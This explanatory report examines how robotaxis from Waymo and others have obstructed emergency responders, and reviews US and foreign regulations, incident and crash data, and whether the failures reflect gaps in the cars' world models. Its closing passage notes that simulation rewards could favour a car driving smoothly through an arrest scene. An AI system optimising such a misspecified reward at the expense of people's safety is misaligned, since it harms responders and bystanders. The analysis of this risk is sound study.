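|---|---|
| Answer a responder's call to its emergency line | 30 seconds |
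| Answer a responder who uses the car's two-way voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after the message |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending area messages | 30 business days |
| Review its interaction plan | Every year |

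Whoever answers the call must be able to immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. The 30-second deadline applies only to answering the call, so a company could answer in 10 seconds, spend three minutes checking a badge number and still meet it.

The California DMV's testing rules also require an interaction plan to explain how to find out whether anyone is inside the car, where it is safe to cut the bodywork, and how to put out a fire. The company must publish the plan and update it after incidents with responders if changes are needed. If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, police and firefighters must have access to that system. A car with no steering wheel, such as Zoox's robotaxi, may leave them dependent on remote staff.

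California law calls an order to clear an area an "emergency geofencing message". A dispatcher, police officer or firefighter can send one by any commonly available method, and it must say how long the closure will last. Cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter, according to the California DMV's summary of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes, but there is no fixed time by which the cars must be gone.

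At 25 mph, a car covers more than 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one several streets away when the message arrives can still reach the scene before the company has to act. The law also lets an official identify the location by just an address or an intersection, which could cause another misunderstanding like the one in Austin over the size of the exclusion zone.

An agency that has never sent such a message may have to wait up to six weeks while the company sets up the process, so it needs to ask well before its first emergency. The law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, which appears to exclude parades and other planned events. Cities would have to arrange closures for those events with companies in some other way.

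### Can police give a driverless car a ticket?

California police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, dates the change to January 1, 2026, while the law blog Inside Global Tech gives July 1. July is much more plausible, because the law didn't allow notices until the DMV had issued its rules.

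The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company has to send it to the DMV. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. The California State Assembly paper also points out that there is no set penalty and it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices.

Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's progress on school buses, isn't much bothered by the lack of a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, he argues that several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that "just keeping score" could arguably be enough. That seems right if the DMV acts on the score.

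The California DMV now has more ways to restrict a company's autonomous vehicles. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate a voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now also lets it limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. It can do this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the term it used when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. It can also immediately suspend the permit for cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of November, so this rule, as written, would have let the DMV take those cars off ordinary streets too.

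Companies must also report "immobilizations" to the DMV, including how long the car was stopped and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. This should produce much better data than San Francisco's firefighters could collect in 2023. However, a stop counts only if the car can't continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The Cruise car that blocked a ladder truck at a burning apartment building that July probably wouldn't count, because it later drove off by itself.

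### Texas and Arizona

Texas used to let companies run driverless cars without a state licence. Under a 2025 law, they now need an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) and must file an interaction plan with the state's Department of Public Safety. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, the same day as the Dallas explosion.

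TxDMV's handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), summarizes the requirements for operators, which are a plan, an authorization, insurance, registration, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law. It mentions no deadline for answering a call and no duty to keep cars out of an area.

TxDMV can act against a company only if its car is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, which includes creating a substantial risk of death. A car that holds up an ambulance carrying a dying patient would presumably meet that standard. A car that blocks a fire station for eight minutes might not if the call turns out to be a false alarm, even though the crew couldn't have known that at the time.

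Texas cities can't fill these gaps because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* bars them from regulating automated vehicles. Austin can ask Waymo for a larger exclusion zone after a shooting, but it apparently can't require one by ordinance.

By late February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 interaction plans from 16 companies. Patrol officers are unlikely to memorise them all. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, a proposed Texas rule would require each vehicle to carry a QR code that links to its plan. This would help a little, but an officer would still have to walk up to the car, scan the code and read the plan, even if the car was blocking an ambulance.

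Arizona has relied on interaction plans for longer than California. A company must give the state police a plan before it runs cars without a driver. It must also declare in writing that the cars can obey traffic law, and accept that it may get a ticket if they don't. Arizona can therefore ticket a company where California can only issue a notice, but unlike California's rules, Arizona's were not built around response times.

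Even a good plan fails if the vehicle doesn't respond to people. KJZZ reports that in June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot entered a SWAT operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not respond when police ordered it to leave.

### Rules outside the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Such a driver doesn't drive through an armed arrest, so in principle the standard covers social hazards even if nobody has listed them. The standard is also vague, and a lot will depend on how regulators test it.

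The Act requires the authority that issues permits for automated passenger services to consult the emergency services likely to be affected before it grants one. Regulators can fine companies, and special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line, must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and wait for a human "technical supervisor" to approve it. This could allow a car that is blocking an ambulance to move out of the way, but the ambulance would have to wait until the supervisor responds.

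UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply but the United States does not, covers automated lane keeping in cars that still have a driver. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, and the driver must be ready to take over. The regulation is a poor model for robotaxis because a police officer who steps into the road in front of one has no driver to talk to.

### The regulator's letter of July 2026

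On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US regulator NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems, alleging a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

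Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term safety engineers use when a system works as built but its design doesn't cover the situation. He also denied that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Rarity matters because developers can't prepare a car for everything, and they reasonably give less effort to events that almost never happen. But a large fleet meets emergency vehicles all the time, as Cruise's figures for 2023 showed. Morrison's argument is weaker for scenes such as armed arrests, which are much rarer than passing ambulances.

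NHTSA told developers in a letter that it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and that it would use its enforcement powers against those that didn't address significant safety concerns. The letter named no company, set no performance standard and was not a binding rule, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's review of that summer's policy (Fischer, 2026). A recall, by contrast, obliges a company to fix the defect.

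Fischer's review, dated July 31, doesn't report any solutions from the companies, although the meetings were due by then. It does report that on July 30 NHTSA opened a public docket for new federal guidance on driverless vehicles, the first update since 2017, with responder interactions as one of its subjects. The agency also announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard. In the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so more cars will arrive before the standard is finished.

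In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would turn much of the letter into law. It would require:

- a 24-hour hotline that answers within 30 seconds
- compliance within two minutes when officials close an area, for up to 72 hours
- response guides in a standard international format, updated within five days of a material change
- an NHTSA rule within two years on how well vehicles must support responders' work

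Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties. The first two items closely resemble California's law, but the last would be new. A common format would also help officers facing 18 different plans.

The Transportation Department also wants Congress to create a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, to avoid a "patchwork". Companies reasonably object that 50 different hotline rules would be a nuisance. But if the programme overrode California's deadlines before federal ones existed, responders would lose the strictest protection they have.

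### What responders want

Virginia Tech's transportation institute, the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the US Justice Department produced a white paper on these encounters, based partly on a survey of 378 police and other first responders. According to a summary on a criminal justice blog, *Who's at Fault When There's No Driver* (2025), the paper distinguishes between direct interactions (such as reaching into a car to help a victim), indirect interactions (such as hand signals and sirens) and exchanges of information (such as registration papers).

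Responders doubted whether driverless cars would recognise an officer standing in the road, follow traffic directions, or be safe to work around after a crash, given their high-voltage batteries. Interaction plans address the batteries and the paperwork fairly well, but they do much less to help a car respond to an officer in the road, because instructions to the officer cannot make the car's software recognise a raised hand.

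Some officers suggested that police might have to adopt standard motions and equipment that the software can recognise. This could work because police signals are already partly standardised, and clearer signals would help human drivers too. But it would shift the work of adapting from the companies to the police. It also wouldn't help vehicles respond to bystanders, such as a neighbour who runs into the road outside a burning house.

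In 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of developers, published a voluntary best practice on how fleets of driverless vehicles should interact with first responders. The consortium belongs to SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which is NHTSA's partner in writing the national performance standard, so the industry's approach will probably influence that standard. The developers know how the cars work, but they may also prefer a standard that their cars can already meet.

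### Do the rules start too late?

Most of these rules take effect once a car is already in the way. At the arrest in Los Angeles, an officer would have had to turn away from a suspect held at gunpoint to call a hotline, even if someone had answered at once. Interaction plans have the same problem because they describe a stationary car and a responder who has time to deal with it.

Robotaxis also give emergency responders extra work. A firefighter can usually get a human driver who is blocking a fire engine to move by shouting, but with a robotaxi the firefighter may have to identify the operator, phone it, read out a licence plate and prove who they are. Dispatchers also lost time on Waymo's hotline during San Francisco's power cut.

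Waymo says it designs its cars to detect sirens and lights and yield on their own, and that it prepares responders for the remaining cases. Since 2019, it has published protocols for interacting with its cars, developed with police and fire agencies. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at 150 or more agencies. With the Governors Highway Safety Association, it also offers a free online course on how the cars behave, how to approach them, and how to get passengers out or disconnect the battery.

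Training probably helped the officer who moved the car in Austin, but it also takes time. If each of those 35,000 people spent just one hour on it, the total would be about 17 years of full-time work, most of it presumably at public expense. And even a well-trained firefighter can't fight a fire while moving a stuck robotaxi.

California's one rule about how the cars themselves behave is that a company must certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to emergency vehicles as traffic law requires. But the company makes this certification itself, and a system designed to respond to fire engines can still do it badly. A performance standard with a test, such as the one NHTSA is developing, would be better. The test would have to include scenes that are still unfolding when the car arrives, and run long enough to catch a car that stops correctly and then starts moving again.

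Orders to clear an area are the most promising rule in force because they can work before a car arrives. If California's law had applied to the Austin shooting, and a dispatcher had sent an order within five minutes of the first emergency call, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet away about a minute before its car blocked the ambulance. But someone has to remember to send the order to every company with cars nearby in the first minutes of a mass shooting.

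Dispatch computers could close areas to robotaxis automatically. If San Francisco had 400 serious emergency calls a day, and each closed a circle 200 metres in radius for half an hour, about eight circles would be active at a time on average. They would cover roughly one square kilometre, or less than 1% of the city. The number of calls is a guess, and a closure on a main road would cause more trouble than its area suggests, but the disruption to robotaxi companies looks minor compared with the harm of blocking an ambulance. Automatic closures would help less in an arrest like the one in Los Angeles, because no dispatcher could know in advance where the chase would end.

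## How common are these failures, and do human drivers do better?

Nobody knows how often driverless cars get in the way of emergencies, because companies rarely have to report incidents without a collision. Crashes are much better documented, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. It is unclear whether human drivers do better around ambulances, arrests and fire hoses, since no agency seems to keep a comparable count for them.

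### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at any time during the impact or the 30 seconds before it. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. Most other crashes go into a monthly report.

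Under this definition, Waymo did not have to report the robotaxi that drove past a suspect being held at gunpoint in Los Angeles, or the one that blocked an ambulance in Austin. Running over a fire hose is probably reportable only if the car damages the hose. The order does cover a driverless car that contributes to somebody else's collision. The data would therefore include a crash in which an ambulance swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a parked car, but not a ten-minute delay while the ambulance waited behind the robotaxi.

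NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash, and it looks for them in complaints and news reports. This is a sensible way to find defects, since one video can reveal one, but it favours incidents that somebody filmed. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers didn't give the number of cases of interference the agency had found.

### The 2026 renewal

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to let it collect these reports for another three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) answers 14 public comments and leaves the order unchanged. The last real changes took effect in June 2025, when the agency dropped its one-day deadline for some reports and exempted some minor collisions.

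NHTSA declined to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because reporting them would burden the companies. It also declined to add fleet mileage, because it uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare technologies. The argument about burden is weak for a narrow category such as delays to emergency crews. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours. At that rate, reporting the 55 incidents that San Francisco firefighters had recorded by August 2023 would have taken companies about 110 hours, compared with the 19,208 hours a year that the agency expects the whole order to require. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and a proposed rule could give critics another chance to ask for changes.

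The officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration in the United States and Canada supported the renewal. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) asked for a data field showing whether a car was within its operational design domain when it crashed. NHTSA replied that its form already had one. The association didn't ask for reports of interference that didn't involve a crash.

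The association worried mainly about the new damage threshold. The order requires a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or hit the other vehicle. The association thought a crash had to meet both conditions, so the gap is smaller than it feared. The order now leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits the driverless car and does $1,000 or less in damage. For example, if a fire engine scraped a stopped robotaxi while squeezing past and did $800 of damage, the company wouldn't have to report it.

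### The counts that exist

Austin keeps the broadest public list of incidents. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff compile it from reports by other city departments and residents' calls to the 3-1-1 service line. They don't validate the reports, and they leave out incidents that appear only on social media. The Texas Tribune found 230 entries in March 2026, and The Austin Chronicle later found 248. The list covers every operator and mixes collisions with stalled cars and ignored police directions.

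The other counts are narrower.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total | How they collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Austin | Incidents of all kinds since 2023, all operators | 248 | Unchecked reports from staff and residents |
| San Francisco Fire Department | Interference with crews, to August 2023 | 55 | Forms that crews filled in when something went wrong |
| Austin school district | Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | 25 | Bus cameras, with people checking the video |
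| Waymo | Entries into closed freeway lanes and construction zones, 2026 | 24 | Company's own findings, filed with two recalls |
| Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more in the December 2025 power cut | 1,593 | Company's own figures for one day |

These totals can't be added up or compared because they cover different cities, periods and companies. A two-minute stop is also a much lower threshold for counting a failure than a fire officer's written complaint.

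California should eventually have better figures. According to the California State Assembly paper on the new rules, companies there must now report both immobilizations and total miles, so the state can calculate a rate. That rate will cover only cars that somebody has to move. For each immobilization, companies must also report whether several of their cars got stuck together.

### A rough rate for Austin

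Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number per mile fell.

Austin has enough public data for a rough estimate of interference. Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*, a blog post that quotes the Austin American-Statesman, gives the share of reported incidents in which robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions as 25% between July 2023 and June 2026. A quarter of 248 is 62. Waymo had driven 21.064 million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If all 62 incidents involved Waymo's cars, the rate is

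62 ÷ 21.064 ≈ 2.9 incidents per million miles.

That is one for every 340,000 miles. The answer changes a great deal with a different denominator.

| Denominator | Size | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All driverless miles | 21.1 million | 2.9 per million miles |
| Miles with a passenger, if they are half the total | 10.5 million | 5.9 per million miles |
| Emergency encounters, if there is one every 100 miles | 211,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
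| Emergency encounters, if there is one every 1,000 miles | 21,100 | 1 in 340 |
| Emergency encounters, if there is one every 10,000 miles | 2,100 | 1 in 34 |

The estimate uses the passenger share from California, where Waymo drives nearly half its miles without passengers, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The encounter rates are guesses, and they affect the result most. With 62 incidents, the cars look reliable if every passing siren counts as an encounter, but they could be failing once in every few dozen encounters if the term covers only streets where police or firefighters are at work.

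The count of 62 is also uncertain. Some of those cars blocked traffic when there was no emergency, and some belonged to other companies, including Cruise, which was operating in Austin in 2023. If only half were Waymo's, each of the rates above would halve. But many incidents were probably never reported to the city, so the true number could also be higher.

The rate for human drivers is even harder to establish, because nobody files a report when a delivery van blocks a fire engine for 20 seconds and then moves. The exception is driving around school buses, where cameras record everyone and Waymo's cars were probably worse than the average Austin driver in autumn 2025. A fire department could make a fair comparison by putting cameras on its engines, counting every vehicle that held up a crew, and noting which ones had no driver.

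### The crash record

Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 841 fewer crashes in total. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

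Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It weights this human data toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

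*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reached a similar result by another method. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, so that trivial scrapes wouldn't count against the robotaxis. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to publish it.

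Neither comparison is perfect. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". Robotaxis also often have nobody inside to get hurt, and the car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain differences this large.

### What an average leaves out

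Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a single viral video. He is right about crashes, but no such data exist for interference with emergencies, and videos are much of the evidence there.

Waymo's 82% leaves out the times its cars passed a school bus or drove through an arrest, because none of those episodes involved a collision. It would also leave out the death of a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. Weighing interference against crashes means comparing the harm they do. In Austin, Waymo's rates imply nearly 60 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. The city's list suggests about 62 cases of blocked traffic or ignored police. Almost every one of those cases would have had to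 injure somebody to cancel out the benefit, and nothing on the public record suggests anything close to that. Unless a great deal of harm has gone unreported, Waymo's cars have very probably reduced injuries overall.

Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argued in 2024 that a safe vehicle has to stay within legal and ethical constraints as well as keep its overall risk low. People already hold human drivers to this standard. A driver who has never crashed still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. The people who bear the risk may also be different from those who benefit. A robotaxi can give its passenger a safer ride and still delay an ambulance for someone who has never used the service.

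No driver, human or automated, follows every rule every time. A regulator that allowed no blocked ambulances would have to ban human drivers too. It would therefore need to decide how many failures to tolerate per encounter, which requires the missing data on the number of encounters. Koopman and Widen's argument is a good reason to measure this failure rate separately, rather than treat a low crash rate as a substitute.

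### One error in every car

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together, as Waymo's did at closed freeway lanes. Suppose 1,000 human drivers reach a closed lane, and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it. About 10 will, and more than 20 would be very unusual. Then suppose 1,000 robotaxis share software that has a 1% chance of misreading a given closure, and that they all misread it together. The average is still 10 cars per closure, but all 1,000 drive in at one closure in 100 and none do at the rest. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, and a company would presumably step in long before the thousandth car. According to Rivers, both recalls Waymo filed in November 2026 covered its whole fleet.

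Clusters of failures matter more for emergencies than for ordinary crashes. An ambulance can usually get round one stopped car, but a queue of five may block the street. A city-wide power cut or a mass shooting can make many autonomous cars fail at once, just when emergency crews most need clear roads.

A company can also correct every car at once. Waymo installed its November 2025 school bus update on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, and no campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. Over many years, this advantage may turn out to be the bigger effect. So far, the record is mixed. Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after that update and to enter closed lanes after the summer one. The school bus fault itself arrived in a software release, so an update can also spread a new mistake to every car.

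Engineers can best correct a failure when they know its cause and can reproduce it. After a failure at an armed arrest, the company may have only one recording to learn from, and the next arrest will look different.

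## Do these failures show a gap in world models?

Some of the failures may come from a gap in the cars' world models, but the best-documented ones mostly have other causes. In its recall reports, Waymo attributes failures to wrong predictions, wrong priorities and not recognising construction zones. On East Oltorf Street, a person gave the car a wrong answer about the school bus. The incidents that look most like a failure to understand people, such as the drive past an arrest in Los Angeles, have the least evidence about what the software was doing.

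The argument for a gap has three steps:

1. To act well in these scenes, a driver has to represent people's roles, authority, purposes and norms.
2. Driving software mainly represents geometry and motion.
3. So the software fails where the two come apart, for example when a lane is empty because police have closed it.

### Does a driver have to know what people are doing?

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls driving "a social behavior" and describes his first traffic break, which he encountered after moving to California and had never heard of. When police cars with their lights on swerved about in front of him, he had no rule for the situation, so he worked out what the officers wanted from what they were doing, slowed down and stayed behind them.

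A simple rule, never to overtake a police car with its lights on, would have had the same result on that freeway. But it would also leave a car stuck behind a patrol car that had pulled over to write a ticket. An exception for patrol cars that have pulled over would fail when the officer has parked there to close the road. Rules work much better for standard signs, such as a school bus's stop arm.

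Knowing what a scene means isn't enough either. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street even though they presumably knew what school buses are for.

### Does the software represent only shapes and motion?

That description doesn't fit Waymo's current system. Understanding AI reports that a foundation model (a large, general-purpose neural network) controls the company's commercial cars, and that Waymo trains it end to end, adjusting all its parts together to improve the driving. Waymo calls it a "world model". It produces "semantic attributes" for objects as well as their positions, and includes a vision-language model for interpreting unusual scenes.

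The school bus fault is especially hard to attribute to software that represents only geometry. The cars drove on because the software calculated that they might be impeding a priority vehicle. A bus's shape and speed don't make it a priority vehicle, and a car impedes another vehicle only if that vehicle is trying to go somewhere. So the software represented a social courtesy but applied it at the wrong moment.

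Still, Waymo's engineers had chosen that category in advance. A system can have labels for buses, police cars and flaggers but no general way to infer that officers aiming at a suspect need the space in front of them clear. The vision-language model might be able to make such inferences, but Waymo's descriptions of it don't include a success rate.

### Do the cars fail where the two come apart?

These failures do show a gap in world models, but a list of failures at arrests, fires and school buses can't show by itself that social meaning is the difficulty, because it leaves out failures in other scenes. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane it might not be able to cross and slow down without stopping.

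The failure at the flood resembles what several cars did at social hazards, even though a flood has no rights or intentions. One car, for example, slowed at the arrest in Los Angeles and then kept moving. A planner that gives too little weight to an uncertain danger ahead could produce both errors. If so, a better understanding of police work would not fix either one.

### Five explanations

Suppose police have strung tape across a street and a driverless car drives through it. There are five broad explanations:

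- Missed cue: the sensors or perception software never picked out the tape.
- Missed meaning: the software detected a thin plastic strip, but didn't classify the street as closed.
- Misprediction: the software wrongly forecast that an officer walking towards the tape was about to lift it.
- Wrong priority: the software classified the street as closed, but gave more weight to something else, such as clearing the way for a siren behind.
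- Human error: a remote agent told the car that the street was open, or the company never specified what its cars should do about tape.

A missed meaning is the kind of failure we would expect if the argument about world models is right. A misprediction may also support the argument, if the software made a wrong forecast because it had no good representation of what somebody wanted. The other three would still be failures in a system with an excellent model of the social world.

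The table assigns the main incidents to these explanations. "Too thin" means that the public evidence doesn't show what the software did.

| Incident | Possible explanations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest in Los Angeles, 2025 | Missed meaning or wrong priority | Too thin |
| Police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, 2026 | Missed cue or missed meaning | Too thin |
| Delivery robot in Hollywood, 2022 | Human error (a bystander lifted the tape), perhaps also missed meaning | Too thin |
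| Hoses and caution tape in San Francisco, 2023 | Missed cue or missed meaning | Too thin |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280, 2026 | Missed meaning or misprediction | Too thin |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Too thin |
| School buses after the November 2025 update, except East Oltorf Street | Unknown | Too thin |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Missed cue or missed meaning | Waymo's recall report |
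| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Wrong priority, missed meaning or both | Waymo's recall report |
| Officer directing traffic by hand, 2026 recall | Missed cue or missed meaning | Short statement by Waymo |
| School buses, autumn 2025 (12 citations) | Misprediction and wrong priority | Waymo's recall report |
| School bus on East Oltorf Street, January 2026 | Human error | NTSB's preliminary report |
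| Fire truck collision in San Francisco, 2023 | Misprediction | Cruise's preliminary analysis |
| Cars stopped across the road in Austin and Dallas, 2026 | Wrong priority | Statements by Waymo |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Human error (too few remote staff for the surge, and an over-cautious rule) | Waymo's filing and city records |

The public evidence does not clearly establish a missed meaning in any incident. A missed meaning is possible in eight of the 15 rows, but in five of them the evidence is too thin to tell, and in the other three a missed cue or a wrong priority could explain the failure instead.

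How a failure is explained depends partly on where the evidence comes from. When a video shows a car driving past a man at gunpoint, most viewers will conclude that the car did not understand the scene, although a car that understood it but had the wrong priorities would look the same. Recall reports come from companies, which naturally describe a fault in terms of something their engineers can change. They are therefore unlikely to report that the software has no concept of a police operation, even if that is true.

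### How far the recalls support the claim

According to the recall information NHTSA published, Waymo attributed the construction-zone failures to poor recognition and wrong priority. Poor recognition suggests a gap in the cars' world models if they located each cone but had no representation of the closed lane, but not if they failed to detect some of the cones or signs. Wrong priority is evidence against a gap, because software has to represent a closure in some form before it can rank the closure too low.

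It is less clear whether the misprediction at school buses shows a gap in world models. A driver who knew why the bus had stopped would also know that the bus driver wasn't trying to get past anyone, so a better model of the bus driver's purpose would have prevented the error. But a ranking could prevent it too, because the cars already recognised the bus and its signals in these cases. Waymo's November 2025 fix resembled such a ranking.

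Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic may turn out to be the best support for the claim. Waymo issued it after a collision involving one of its cars. According to Claims Journal, the car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped, so the car presumably drove off once the officer was out of sight.

An order to wait still applies when a truck comes between the driver and the officer. If the software counted the officer's raised hand only while a camera could detect it, it was missing this basic fact about authority. But it may just have lost track of a person behind an obstacle, which could also happen with a cyclist behind a van.

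### What learned world models predict

"World model" refers to several kinds of software. Some run in the car and forecast what will happen next, while others generate artificial scenes for training and testing. Most learn by predicting part of a recording. The training software compares the prediction with the actual recording and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

*GAIA-1* (2023), from the British driverless car company Wayve, is an early example. One network turns each video frame into tokens, each standing for a visual pattern from a fixed list. A second network uses the earlier tokens, text and the car's actions to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. It adds its prediction to the sequence and repeats the process, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a rollout. A third network turns the predicted tokens into realistic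 video.

The usual penalty in this kind of training is

loss = −log(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at 50% costs 0.69, and one that it rated at 1% costs 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the tokens, so anything that takes up few tokens or seldom happens has little effect.

GAIA-1 learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London, recorded between 2019 and 2023, according to *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024). A person who drives an hour a day would take about 13 years to drive that much. If a driver comes across an armed arrest once in 5,000 hours, which is only a guess, the recordings would contain about one.

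Prediction can still teach a model something about social facts. Suppose the recordings include many traffic breaks, and the drivers always stay behind the patrol cars. Predicting this lowers the model's loss, so training can lead it to learn an internal signal for "nobody passes these cars", even though no engineer has labelled it. This is probably the best objection to the idea that a system trained on video must be unable to recognise authority. But the model may learn something narrower, such as that traffic tends to be slow near flashing lights.

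Newer models vary in what they predict. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes GAIA-2, which extends Wayve's approach to several camera views with more consistent geometry. It also describes OccWorld, which predicts how the space around the car will be occupied and how the car will move. In a model like OccWorld, a lane closed with cones is as empty as an open lane, except where the cones stand.

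The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that predicting every detail of a video wastes effort on things like the flutter of leaves. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead turns parts of an image or video into lists of numbers and predicts the numbers for a part it can't see, which lets it ignore unpredictable detail. Its usefulness for social hazards depends on whether it keeps small but important details, such as a police badge.

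*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, argues that JEPA, its video version V-JEPA 2 and Google DeepMind's Genie all model the physical world but not the laws of people's mental states. This fairly describes what their designers intended, but such models may still have learned some social regularities from video.

### Could a simulator stage an arrest?

A world model could probably produce the appearance of a scene that is dangerous for social reasons. Waymo (2026) describes its Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulator with text, with driving inputs, or by setting the road layout, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users.

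Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a drive out of a raging fire. None shows an arrest, a fire crew at work or an officer directing traffic. The drive out of the fire is the closest to an evacuation, but evacuations are difficult mainly because of the other people involved.

If engineers script the officers' reactions in a simulated arrest, the scene is only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of police work. If the model instead generates the reactions from a text prompt, it relies on its training videos, which presumably include many arrests but hardly any in which an empty car turns into the space between the officers and the suspect. The simulated officers might then carry on as though the car weren't there.

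That would be a serious problem, because Waymo's driving software learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. A car that drives smoothly past the simulated suspect hits nobody and makes good progress. Unless the simulated officers react, or somebody has written a penalty for entering the scene, training will reward what the car did in Los Angeles, even if the simulation looks perfectly realistic.

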